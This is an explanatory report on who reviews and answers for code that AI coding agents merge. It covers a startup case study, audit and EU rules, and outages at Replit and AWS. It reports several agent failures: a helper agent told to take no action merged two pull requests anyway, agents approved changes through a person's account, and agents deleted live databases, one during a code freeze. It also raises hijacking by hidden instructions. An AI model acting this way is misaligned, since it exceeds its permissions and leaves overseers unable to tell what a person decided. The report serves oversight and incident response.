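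On 1 October, while enforcement was off, a script merged four pull requests that had not passed the required test. Three had failed it, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. After a failed job was re-run, the script had checked a combined summary of the pull request's checks instead of the required test on the head revision. The failure came from a date-dependent test that was also failing on the main branch, so it may not have indicated a fault in any of the four changes. The company's change log recorded all four as passing, but GitHub's record of the individual test runs was correct.

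On 14 October, the agent merged a stack of seven pull requests in 58 seconds, and six of them failed the gate check. GitHub didn't stop these merges because they went into working branches, and the company protected only main and production. The merges also broke no rule, since Bashi AI intended to check only the combined change. When that change was ready for main, GitHub cancelled the engineer's earlier approval because the head revision had changed. The engineer approved the new revision, the required test passed, and the change was merged.

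The stack's history could still mislead an auditor. GitHub lists seven merges by Manji, although an agent planned and carried them out, and six of the approvals are for revisions that were later replaced. The final approval covers 1,325 changed lines across 56 files. The engineer approved these changes 34 minutes after the agent had combined the pull requests, and the record doesn't show how closely they examined the combined change.

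Written instructions are weak evidence of what an agent did, so an auditor who finds an instruction not to merge cannot conclude that the agent obeyed it. In August a session started a helper agent for research and explicitly told it to report back and take no action. The helper merged two pull requests anyway, and the team learned of this from a routine query, not from the helper's report. The team later gave its agents 45 standing corrections, but technical controls fully enforced only three of them.

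Manji doesn't think agents created a new kind of weakness. Long before coding agents existed, people shared logins, bypassed rules that were written down but not enforced, and wrote scripts that read the wrong status. A person running a similar script could also have merged the stack in under a minute. But agents at Bashi AI ran such routines many times a day, so each weakness had more chances to cause a problem.

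### What each source can establish

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's review, test and merge records | Which account approved or merged which revision, when, and whether the required test had passed | Who was using the account, what anyone read, and who decided |
| Agent transcripts | Which session issued a command, and what review its model carried out first | Whether a person made the decision, and anything done outside the saved sessions |
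| The reviewer's own account | What the reviewer remembers reading, what they left to agents, and why they accepted the change | Whether their memory is accurate |

Only the transcripts revealed the agents behind Manji's approvals, and Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days. Manji could therefore recover sessions only from 14 September onwards. By the following spring, an investigator would have found only GitHub's records unless someone had saved the transcripts.

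Manji also had transcripts only from his own machine, so he couldn't test whether agents had submitted any of the 259 approvals from the engineers' accounts after 28 September. The 192 merges that rested on an engineer's approval are more likely to reflect a person's decision, but he couldn't confirm that a person decided each one.

GitHub can record more about actions it identifies as an agent's. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, enterprise owners can filter the audit log for Copilot's activity over the last 180 days. The entries mark the actor as an AI agent, name the person who initiated the event and identify the agent session if there was one. This would help an investigator find the right transcript. But a person can start an agent without deciding to accept its work, and the marker is unlikely to help when another company's agent uses a person's login. Bashi AI's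 GitHub plan also didn't include programmatic access to the audit log.

### What the two engineers said they read

Two days after the cutoff, Manji asked the engineers, whom he calls E1 and E2, how they reviewed agents' work. He had them rate, out of five, their agreement with the statement that they read and understood every changed line. E1 answered three and E2 four. E1 reads much of each diff but not all of it. E1's review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checks their findings, decides whether to block the change, and reads the exact text before it goes out under E1's name. E2 looks at the tests that the agent wrote and watches for needless complexity.

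By this account, a person did decide E1's approvals, but relied on an agent's reading to do so. That person did more than click a button, but less than most people would assume from a written review. Relying on the agent also limits what the review can catch. If the online shop's colleague worked this way and her review agent never checked what happens when the payment provider responds late, she could confirm every finding and still approve the change that causes the double charge.

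The engineers approved so much code that it is plausible nobody read all of it. They gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days when they approved anything. The 922-line pull request was close to the median size among similar ones. If that size was typical of what they approved, 6.5 approvals would cover about 6,000 changed lines. Some of those lines may have needed little attention, but few people could read that many closely in a day while also doing their own programming.

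Repeat approvals make the record harder to interpret. After 28 September GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the head revision had changed, and reviewers approved nearly all of those pull requests again. In 29 cases the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. E1 said that approving an unchanged diff again took almost no effort. The gate check rightly counts only the approval on the final revision, but the reviewer may have done the careful reading before an earlier approval.

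GitHub can also record a conditional approval as an ordinary one. On 16 October E1 approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition, written in the approval text, that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were then merged through Manji's account without the fix. An auditor who read only the approval status would correctly conclude that an engineer had approved the changes, but would miss the condition.

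Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. E1 ran one test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated checks had passed. E2's example was trying values at the limits of what the code should accept. They thought review added little when they only read the diff or confirmed what the tests had already established.

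Both people were answering their manager's questions about how carefully they work, so they had some reason to make their reviews sound thorough. That makes E1's admission of partial reading more credible. Their answers can't establish what happened on a particular pull request.

### No record that anyone verified the change

Farrag and Saber found the same gap in the documentation of coding tools. GitHub's terms for individual users make them responsible for reviewing, testing and validating an AI's output before they use it, and Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions. Farrag and Saber examined nine events, from assigning a task to deployment, for each of four tools and found no documented record that would show a user had done this. The documented records show that someone or something took an action, such as submitting a review, but not that anyone checked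 the code.

Careful checking can also go unrecorded. If no rule requires an approval, the shop's colleague could study the retry fix for an hour and merge it without submitting a review.

GitHub's audit log is even less informative than the pull request. Its documented entry for a submitted review has no field for whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, and GitHub keeps log entries for 180 days. The review record that Manji used, which GitHub keeps separately, does distinguish an approval from a comment and identifies the account and revision. It includes the basis for the approval only if the reviewer wrote it down. Farrag and Saber conclude that after seven months the published record can't show who endorsed a change and on what basis, which seems too strong with regard to who endorsed it.

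Public pull requests often lack this explanation too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) notes that reviewers often express their judgement through informal comments or small corrections that formal review labels don't capture. According to Farrag and Saber, its researchers inspected 717 human-reviewed agent pull requests by hand. They found no visible interaction on 5.5% of those merged and no reason for the decision on 33.1% of those rejected. Someone may have read the code without commenting, but that leaves an investigator nothing to examine.

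In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) call approval that no longer depends on understanding "ritual review". They expect it to replace informed review once agents produce changes faster than a reviewer can understand them. More automated tests can make this worse by giving the reviewer more reasons to approve without opening the code. Their argument is conceptual, and they give no data on when a reviewer reaches that point. Bashi AI's approval script is an example of approval tied to test results, although a model had reviewed the code beforehand.

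Farrag and Saber acknowledge the objection that verification may be impossible to record usefully, since reading leaves no natural trace and a mandatory form may show only that reviewers complied. But an imperfect record can still help if others can test what it contains. For example, they can check a reviewer's note that the payment provider charges twice unless each request has a reference number, whereas a ticked box gives them no such claim to check.

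Their finding of no record deserves some caution, since later readers overturned most of the study's formal claims that a tool lacked some kind of gate or record. Farrag and Saber say that the share of claims overturned should affect how much weight their broader claim gets. The documents also date from August 2026 and don't include GitHub's pages on signed build records. But two people read the tools' documentation in full with this question in mind, and Manji then found the same gap in a working repository, using different evidence.

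### One company, studied by its own technical lead

The 27% figure comes from one startup, Bashi AI, which had three engineers and kept its rule on for two weeks. It shouldn't serve as an estimate for other companies. Many teams don't let agents approve anything, and some give them separate accounts. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a valid approval doesn't prove that a person decided.

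Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the study, with Claude's help on the analysis and the text. His account of when enforcement was on relies partly on the change log that had wrongly recorded four merges as passing. He used that log only for dates and causes, and took the gate results from GitHub's records. Most of his findings are unflattering to a company about to be audited, so he had little reason to invent them. He may still have left out incidents he didn't notice or didn't think worth recording.

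Outsiders can't fully check Manji's work because client confidentiality prevents him from publishing the code or the transcripts, though he plans to release the scripts behind the gate check. The matching of approvals to agent sessions most needs independent confirmation, since it can't be seen in GitHub's records. One of the 30 matches checked by hand was wrong, so a few of the 71 could be wrong too, but that wouldn't change the conclusion.

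No auditor has examined the evidence either. Manji expects an auditor to assume that he gave the 71 approvals himself unless the company discloses how they came about, which he intends to do. He also plans to give the agents their own accounts before the audit, but three days after the cutoff they were still using his.

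## What responders to an incident need to know about the mode

Engineers responding to an incident have to act within minutes or hours, whereas an auditor can spend weeks working out who approved a change. Several of the engineers' decisions depend on whether a person reviewed the change that caused the incident. Suppose the online shop's retry fix merged without anyone's approval, and ten days later customers complain that the shop charged them twice.

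### A bad change or an attack

At first the engineers have only the complaints, which could be the result of a faulty change, an error at the payment provider or an intruder in the shop's systems. The outages of November 2026 prompted a webinar called *Breach or bad deploy?* from incident.io, which sells incident-response software. In its notice for the webinar, the company suggests that the first hour inside the affected businesses "likely looked the same either way".

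Those outages began on 12 November with Microsoft 365. Within days the US aviation regulator had halted flights nationwide, and JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple had reported problems. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. Some experts doubted this, including Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, who told Walker that the outages had "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". The cluster may also have looked more alarming than it was. Users filed more problem reports that week than in any other week of the past year, but the 30-day total of major outages was three, compared with the usual five.

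Within a day, on 13 November, Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" and blamed an earlier network upgrade, according to Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry"*. Within three days it had traced the failure to a defect in a July update. That defect could have caused the failure without an agent, so there is little reason to doubt the denial. But responders have to ask separately whether an agent did something to the live network and whether an AI tool wrote the faulty code, and Microsoft's statement combined the two questions.

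If a suspect change was approved, responders can quickly check for an intruder by asking the owner of the approving account whether they approved it. If people on the team submit their own approvals, a "no" strongly suggests a stolen login. If agents approve through people's accounts, as at Bashi AI, a "no" may only mean that an agent did its usual work, so it is no longer a useful warning.

### Finding the change and someone to explain it

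Responders usually look first at what changed recently. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, cites a tracker of 63 significant outages at four large internet companies since 2020 and says a change set off the vast majority. Git lists the shop's commits the same way whether or not anyone reviewed them. The mode matters more when the engineers want to ask someone about a commit.

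If a colleague reviewed the retry fix, responders can call her. She already knows the code and may remember whether she considered a late response from the provider. If nobody reviewed it, the best person to call is the developer who assigned the task. That developer can explain what the agent was supposed to do but may never have opened the diff.

Responders need to know why code was added because removing it can bring back the problem it solved. The retry loop exists because the shop was losing orders when its provider was slow. An engineer who knows this can revert the loop and warn the sales team that some orders will fail again, rather than risk discovering the lost orders as a second incident.

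The task description usually gives the purpose of the change, but the agent's assumptions are harder to recover. If someone kept the session's transcript, it might show that the agent took a timeout to mean that no payment had gone through. Without the transcript, an agent in a new session could only guess at those assumptions from the code. The transcript may be gone by the time anyone finds the defect. Microsoft's defect lay dormant for more than three months. If Claude Code had written such a change, it would normally have deleted the session's transcript after about 30 days.

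### Containing the damage

The shop's engineers can stop the double charges by reverting one change, once they know which one. A missing review is a reason to examine a change early, but not enough reason to remove it. Restoring the whole system to the last fully reviewed version while they are still looking for the cause can discard many changes the shop needs, though it may seem safe if many recent changes had no reviewer. A shop that makes 400 merges in two weeks would lose about 285 of them by going back ten days, probably including some security fixes.

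An old fault may be impossible to roll back. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a release could not quickly reverse an update from July. Engineers had to write a new update that returned the affected part of Windows to its earlier behaviour. A responder in that position needs people who understand the code well enough to rewrite part of it, and a careful reviewer might be one of them.

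If responders suspect that hidden instructions hijacked the agent, they should revoke every password and access token the session could reach, whether the agent merged the change autonomously or a person carefully reviewed it first. A reviewer approves the diff, which doesn't show whether the session also read a secret and sent it somewhere.

The executor matters more here. If the agent had its own account, the team can disable that account without stopping much else. If it used a developer's login, the team has to revoke the developer's tokens, which interrupts every other session running under that login and may lock out the person the team most needs to talk to. If a session also gave the approval, the team has to revoke the approver's tokens too.

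Stopping the agent may achieve nothing, because the session that wrote the retry fix ended ten days ago. But other sessions may still be producing changes under the same instructions, and they can merge them without a person's approval. The shop could require that approval for every merge until it understands the fault, so its agents can keep working but nothing new goes live unread. If a colleague had reviewed the retry fix, that requirement would already have been in place and failed to stop the fault, so a second reviewer for payment changes would be a better temporary measure. If the team suspects a hijack, it should copy the transcripts before shutting anything down, then stop any session that might have read the same hostile text.

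Responders in a hurry often switch off the merge gate, as scripts at Bashi AI did during a security repair. Each emergency merge made this way adds another unreviewed change. The team should record each one when it happens and have someone review it after the emergency.

### Searching the other 399 merges

Once the engineers have contained the double charges, they need to know whether the same mistake exists elsewhere. The following numbers are invented. The shop made 400 merges in the past two weeks. A person reviewed 310, and the other 90 were agents' changes that nobody reviewed. The session that wrote the retry fix wrote six of the 90. Examining a change takes 15 minutes.

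| What the shop recorded for each merge | Changes to examine first | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the mode nor the session | 399 | About 100 hours |
| The mode | 89 | About 22 hours |
| The mode and a session identifier | 5 | 1 hour 15 minutes |

With both records, one engineer can check the session's other five changes before lunch. The team can then use the mode to find the 84 other changes that nobody reviewed and check those next.

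The shorter lists are only a place to start. Suppose 2% of both the 90 unreviewed changes and the 310 reviewed ones contained a comparable fault when the author finished them, and reviewers caught half of the faults in the changes they reviewed. About two faults would remain among the unreviewed changes and about three among the reviewed ones. The unreviewed changes would have twice the fault rate, so they are worth checking first, but a team that checked only those would miss more than half of the remaining faults.

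Searching by content may also work better than searching by mode. The shop's engineers now know that the fault involves repeating a request after a timeout. If 40 of the 400 merges touched code that contacts an outside service, they could examine those 40 in ten hours without knowing who reviewed them. The session identifier is most useful when the fault has no recognisable pattern. For example, a hijacked agent could have planted a harmful edit in any file, and the most direct way to find it is to list everything the session changed.

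Both records have to be complete. At Bashi AI, only about a third of the agents' pull requests were labelled as agents' work. If it had marked its unreviewed agent changes at the same rate, a search for the mark would find about 30 of the 90. Responders should therefore treat a change with no record as unreviewed, although this will make the list longer.

### Whether review failed or never happened

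After the incident, investigators have to decide what to fix. If the colleague read the retry fix and missed the double charge, the shop might give reviewers more time or a checklist for payment code. If she clicked without reading, the records will show a review that didn't happen, and a checklist won't help unless her workload changes. If nobody was supposed to review it, the investigators should ask why the policy allowed a payment change to merge without review. They should also check whether someone bypassed a rule that required a reviewer.

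The lack of review explains an incident only if a reviewer would probably have noticed the fault, and some faults are nearly invisible in a diff. Microsoft's update passed its load tests because they concentrated on servers with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. A person reading the code might have seen the danger, but testing on the newer machines would have been much more likely to reveal it. The shop can easily check whether review would have helped by giving the original diff, mixed in with a few others, to some colleagues who haven't heard about the incident. If none of them spots the double charge, requiring review is unlikely to prevent the next one.

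The November outages raised a harder version of this question, about what the person who approved a change could see. Bank executives and the National Security Agency reportedly told members of Congress that hurried patches had caused some of the failures. AI models had found so many security flaws that technical teams were trying to fix many at once. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, attributes this account to three unnamed people who spoke to another newspaper and says her own outlet had not verified it. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, cites a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, who separately linked botched patches to the NSA and banking outages.

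On this account, AI found the flaws and people may well have approved every fix, so the records would show human-in-the-loop mode throughout. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini, "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." Shah gave no evidence about a particular bank. Still, an investigator who finds a human approval should ask what the approver saw on screen, including how urgent the AI tool made the flaw sound. If the approver saw only a recommendation and a button, a human review took place but could hardly have caught a bad fix.

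### When the agent changes the live system

In two of the best-known incidents with coding agents, the agents acted directly on running systems, with no merge and no pull request for a colleague to review.

Replit runs a service on which people build applications with an agent. In 2025 the agent deleted data from a user's application database. According to Replit's own account, as summarised by Hall (2026) in *AI code quality*, the company acknowledged the deletion and said it had not sufficiently separated development data from the live application's data. Woodruff describes what is evidently the same event, dates it to July 2025, and stresses that it happened during an explicit code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Neither Hall nor Woodruff mentions anyone approving the deletion.

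Replit responded by separating the two databases by default and keeping the agent away from live data during development. This is more useful than treating the case as an agent disobeying an order, as critics have, because an agent can't delete a database it can't reach. Replit restored the data, though Hall notes that the application could have been broken in the meantime.

The second case is disputed. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper's sources said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the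 engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

Amazon blames the interruption on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It adds that the event affected one service for tracking cloud spending, in a single region, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

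Both accounts describe an agent acting with permissions that were too broad, so they conflict less than the argument about them suggests. A responder has to remove those permissions either way, so it matters little whether the incident is called user error or an AI failure. Amazon's reply also gives some support to the claim about the missing second person, because the company afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

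The two sides also disagree about whether a second incident affected AWS. Amazon called the claim that it did "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The newspaper reported that Amazon posted a postmortem of the December outage internally. Outsiders who haven't read it can't check whether Kiro asked before deleting the environment, or what the engineer saw if it did.

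For incidents like these, responders need a log of the agent's commands and a list of its permissions, neither of which is in the merge history. They may also have no chance to intervene. Woodruff mentions an agent that deleted a startup's live database and all its volume backups in April 2026 with one command that took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it. Only tighter permissions beforehand, or a backup the agent couldn't reach, would have helped.

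### What to tell people outside the team

Apart from any report the law requires, a company has to tell its customers something, usually before the investigation is finished. Microsoft revised its first explanation within the week, including the reason for the reduced server capacity, which it first attributed to an unrelated issue the day before and then, in its *Post Incident Report* (2026), to planned maintenance. The shop should be just as ready to correct what it says about the mode. On the first day it can safely write that the change was approved from a colleague's account, but it should wait to write that a colleague reviewed the change until someone has spoken to her.

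A dispute at Amazon's retail business shows how much the wording can matter. In March 2026 its shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. A document for the meeting about the outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back months, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports this, citing the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. Fortune (2026) adds that CNBC had also seen the original.

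Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The reply and the deleted phrase could both be accurate, at least for that incident, because a change an engineer makes on an AI's advice is AI-assisted even if a person typed every line and a colleague approved it. In its statement, Amazon didn't say what else the tool was allowed to do or whether anyone approved the engineer's action.

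The company may have had a good reason for the deletion, since early drafts often contain guesses that turn out to be wrong. But the public knows about the original wording only because reporters obtained it. If a team keeps each version of an incident report and notes why it removed a suspected cause, later readers can tell whether the team was correcting a mistake or hiding something embarrassing.

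The two sides also disagree about what followed. According to CNBC, a senior executive promised "controlled friction" in a note, for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both could again be true, if the friction was something other than an approval requirement or applied to all engineers, whether or not they use AI tools.

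### Why an 81% figure is weak evidence

Individual cases can't show how often agents' code causes outages, and the most quoted figure is a poor guide. In a summer 2026 survey, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo (InfoQ, 2026, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*). Undo sells debugging tools and benefits if companies worry about bugs in AI-generated code.

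The commercial interest is a reason for caution, but a bigger weakness is that the question covers only whether a company had at least one such incident, and large companies have many incidents. If a company has 20 incidents in six months and each has an 8% chance of involving AI-written code, the chance that at least one does is 81%. The headline figure could therefore be accurate even if AI played no part in more than nine incidents out of ten.

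"Linked to" is also a loose standard. It could cover both Amazon's engineer with the outdated wiki and an agent that deleted a database. The respondents were 300 senior leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, mission-critical software, and they gave their impressions of incidents that others had investigated. The disputes at Amazon show that even people with access to the same internal documents can disagree about whether AI was involved. The survey also can't show that AI made outages more common, because it has no comparison with changes that people wrote unaided.

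The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers have fully understood it. This too is an impression, and it doesn't separate code that nobody reviewed from code that someone approved without understanding. To tell those apart, a company would have to go through its incidents and record for each one what a person had done about the change before it went live.

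## Who answers for a change that no person reviewed

Suppose the online shop's retry fix merged without review and charged 1,000 customers twice before anyone noticed. Someone has to bear the cost, someone has to show what controls the shop applied to the change if an auditor or regulator asks, and colleagues will probably blame somebody. These can be different parties. The shop may owe the refunds, its head of engineering may have to explain the controls, and colleagues may blame the developer whose name is on the commit.

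### What the vendors' contracts require

Vendors' terms consistently make the user responsible for checking what a coding tool produces. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. The vendors typically give users any rights the vendors hold in the generated code, and leave users to make sure it is correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate the output, "including using human review as appropriate". That wording lets the user decide when human review is appropriate, so it doesn't forbid autonomous merging.

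The terms also limit what a user can recover from the vendor. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. If each double charge was $40, the shop has to refund $40,000, but a developer who had paid $200 for a personal account could recover at most $200 from Anthropic. A company would normally sign commercial terms, which Treude didn't examine for Anthropic. OpenAI protects enterprise customers against some claims over its output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

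Treude argues that these terms suit a tool that suggests code to a person who then decides whether to use it. Under them, whatever an agent does counts as the user's own use of the product, however much the agent did alone. Treude wants separate statements of who is responsible for starting, approving, carrying out and merging a change. The paper is short and its findings are preliminary. Such terms also change quickly. GitHub retired what appears to be one of the 14 documents on 5 March, three weeks after Treude last accessed them.

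The contracts also don't mention the steps at which someone might check the code. Farrag and Saber searched 18 policy documents from seven vendors for words naming the nine steps from task assignment to deployment. They found no words for five of the steps, including review and merge. Words for the other four appeared only in unrelated senses, such as the "assignment" of a contract or written "approval" of a settlement. The contracts therefore make the user responsible for the output in general but don't specify who must do what before a merge.

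Clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms makes the user responsible for "evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" the use of any suggestion. Yet Cursor also sells an agent that evaluates pull requests and approves those below a risk limit. Clause 1.7 also makes the user bear the risk of a feature that runs code without manual review, but approving a pull request isn't running code in the ordinary sense. Farrag and Saber found no clause that addresses the approval agent.

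One reply is that delegating a duty doesn't remove it. A company that hires a bookkeeper still answers to the tax office for its accounts, and a customer who lets Cursor's agent evaluate a change still answers for the evaluation. Farrag and Saber accept this as the ordinary reading of the contract, so they don't claim that the terms and the product contradict each other. They object that the approval looks the same whether a person or the agent formed the judgement, so nobody can tell from it whether the customer evaluated the change at all.

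The reply seems right about who bears the risk, but the customer gives up the chance of compensation. A bookkeeper who makes a careless mistake may have to compensate the company, whereas Clause 1.4 leaves the customer with the risk of relying on a suggestion, if an approval counts as a suggestion at all. Farrag and Saber studied the wording of contracts, not their legal effect, and they cite no dispute in which a court had to decide this.

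GitHub's terms require individual users to review and test output, but the three documents that GitHub itself publishes for enterprise customers don't contain this duty. Enterprise customers may still have such a duty under general law, or under Microsoft product terms that Farrag and Saber didn't collect. GitHub's terms for individuals also require a person to accept them on behalf of any machine account, and the account's owner remains responsible for what it does. Giving an agent its own account therefore makes it easier to identify what carried out an action, but doesn't make the agent answerable for it.

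All these contracts are between the vendor and its customer. What the shop owes the people it charged twice depends on its own terms of sale and on consumer law, and pointing out that an agent merged the change is unlikely to help the shop.

### What audit standards accept

Audit standards differ on whether a person has to approve a change. SOC 2's criterion for changes, CC8.1, doesn't mention a person. It appears in *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), published by AICPA, the American professional body for accountants, and requires a company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes, among other steps. Its "points of focus" describe one process for authorising a change before development and another for approving it before implementation. A developer who assigns the retry fix could authorise it, and nothing in the text prevents an agent from approving it.

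The AICPA revised the points of focus in October 2022. According to *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, they now stress separation of duties, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. Wolf & Company calls the additions requirements, but AAFCPAs (2023), another accounting firm, describes the points of focus as only considerations and notes that the criteria themselves haven't changed since 2017. AAFCPAs' description fits the AICPA's text better, since the AICPA presents the points as "important characteristics" of each criterion. An auditor may still ask whether the approver was independent of the author. Neither firm discusses whether two sessions of the same model would count as independent.

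The controls a company describes to its auditor matter more than the wording of CC8.1. If the company states that an engineer other than the author approves every change, an agent's approval breaks that control, even though CC8.1 would have allowed a different one. If the company states that an agent approves low-risk changes under a written policy, the auditor can test whether the agent followed the policy. The 71 agent-submitted approvals at Bashi AI are a problem because they look like evidence that a second engineer approved the changes. Intercom was therefore sensible to ask its auditors before expanding automatic approval.

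SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software against tampering, has four levels of *Source* requirements, and only level 4 requires code review. At that level, two "trusted persons" must agree to the final version of every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent's approval can't count as one of the two.

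The number of reviewers level 4 requires also depends on who uploads the change. One is enough if a developer uploads it, but two are needed if an agent uploads it from its own account. Suppose the shop uses Copilot's cloud agent and requires one approval. GitHub doesn't count an approval from the developer who assigned the task, so the change can merge with one colleague's approval, and that colleague is the only person on record as having agreed to the final code. To reach level 4, the shop would have to require two approvals or argue that the developer who assigned the task was the uploader, which is hard to accept if that developer never saw the code.

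As an exception, SLSA lets an organisation allow a "trusted robot" to merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates libraries, and bots that move code between repositories. The robot must act in explicitly defined contexts, and no single party may be able to influence its identity or code. An agent that takes any task a developer types hardly fits this definition, though one confined to the shop's help pages might. The definition also doesn't cover the main risk with coding agents, which is that an attacker can redirect an agent with hidden instructions without changing its code.

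PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025) is the security standard for businesses that handle card data, so it could cover the shop's payment code. Clause 6.2.3.1, as reproduced on the unofficial reference site WithPCI, requires a separate reviewer only if a company reviews its code manually before release. The reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change.

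However, the standard lets companies review code manually, automatically or both, as WithPCI also shows. An agent's review might count as automated, in which case the clause about a separate reviewer wouldn't apply. On that reading, adding a human reviewer gives a company two duties that it would avoid by relying entirely on agents. An assessor might disagree and take "automated" to mean conventional code scanners. An authorised party must still approve changes to live systems. The standard's guidance, quoted by WithPCI, recommends that "individuals with the appropriate authority and knowledge" understand the impact. That wording suggests a person, but it is good-practice advice and not part of the requirement.

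| Rule | What it requires | Could an agent's approval satisfy the text? |
|---|---|---|
| **SOC 2, CC8.1** | Authorised, tested and approved changes | Yes, if the company's stated controls allow it |
| **SLSA source level 4** | Agreement of two trusted persons | No, unless the organisation exempts the agent as a trusted robot |
| **PCI DSS 6.2.3** | Review before release, manual or automated | Possibly, as an automated review |
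| **PCI DSS 6.2.3.1** | A separate reviewer and management approval, if the review is manual | No |

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. Under Article 26(2), the organisation using it must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

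The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Companies that might be affected can confirm the dates in the Act's current consolidated text.

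Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk class because the Act classifies systems by intended use, and writing software isn't a listed use. The listed uses include hiring, education, policing and assessing an individual's creditworthiness. Farrag and Saber likewise found nothing in the classification that covers coding agents. A tool that used review records to rate engineers could be high-risk, though, because the list includes AI that evaluates workers' performance.

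The Act can also apply indirectly to code that an agent writes. Hiring systems are high-risk under the Act, so the provider of one must have procedures for checking its design and quality, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. That gives the provider a reason to record how it checked each change, but the Act doesn't require a person to approve each change before it is merged.

Even if coding agents were high-risk, Article 14 wouldn't require a person to review every change. It requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. A team that monitored its agents closely and could halt them at any time might comply without reading each diff. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, and its drafters could have made that rule general but didn't.

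The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU, covers more of the code that agents write. An ordinary website is mostly outside it, but an app that the shop's customers install on their phones could be covered, along with the server code the app depends on. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027 and include regular security tests and reviews of the product. The Act doesn't require a person to review each change. It also doesn't distinguish between code from people and code from agents, so a company is still responsible for flaws in agent code that no person reviewed.

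Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. The double charge wouldn't qualify because no attacker exploited the fault. A back door that a hijacked agent had added to the app would qualify once someone used it, whether or not a colleague had approved the change. The company may well have to send the first warning before it knows whether an attacker was involved. If the fault also exposed customers' personal data, EU data-protection law would usually require a separate report within 72 hours.

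The new EU product liability directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by defective software doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, so a thorough human review is not in itself a defence. Records may still matter, because a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The directive covers injury, damaged property and the loss of personal files, but not purely financial losses like the double charge.

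### Blame inside the team

Neither the contracts nor these laws settle whom colleagues will blame. Often the person nearest to a failure takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

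Farrag and Saber see a risk of this with coding agents. Some commits name the agent as author and the developer as co-author, while the vendor's terms make the human side responsible. They add that how a team configures its tools limits the developer's control, however attentive or skilled the developer is. But those terms usually bind a company, so they don't show which employee will be blamed.

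If nobody reviewed the retry fix, the easiest person to identify may be the developer who assigned it or the administrator whose account merged it. Neither necessarily decided that payment changes could merge without review. Whoever set that rule made the decision, perhaps months earlier, and their name won't be on the commit.

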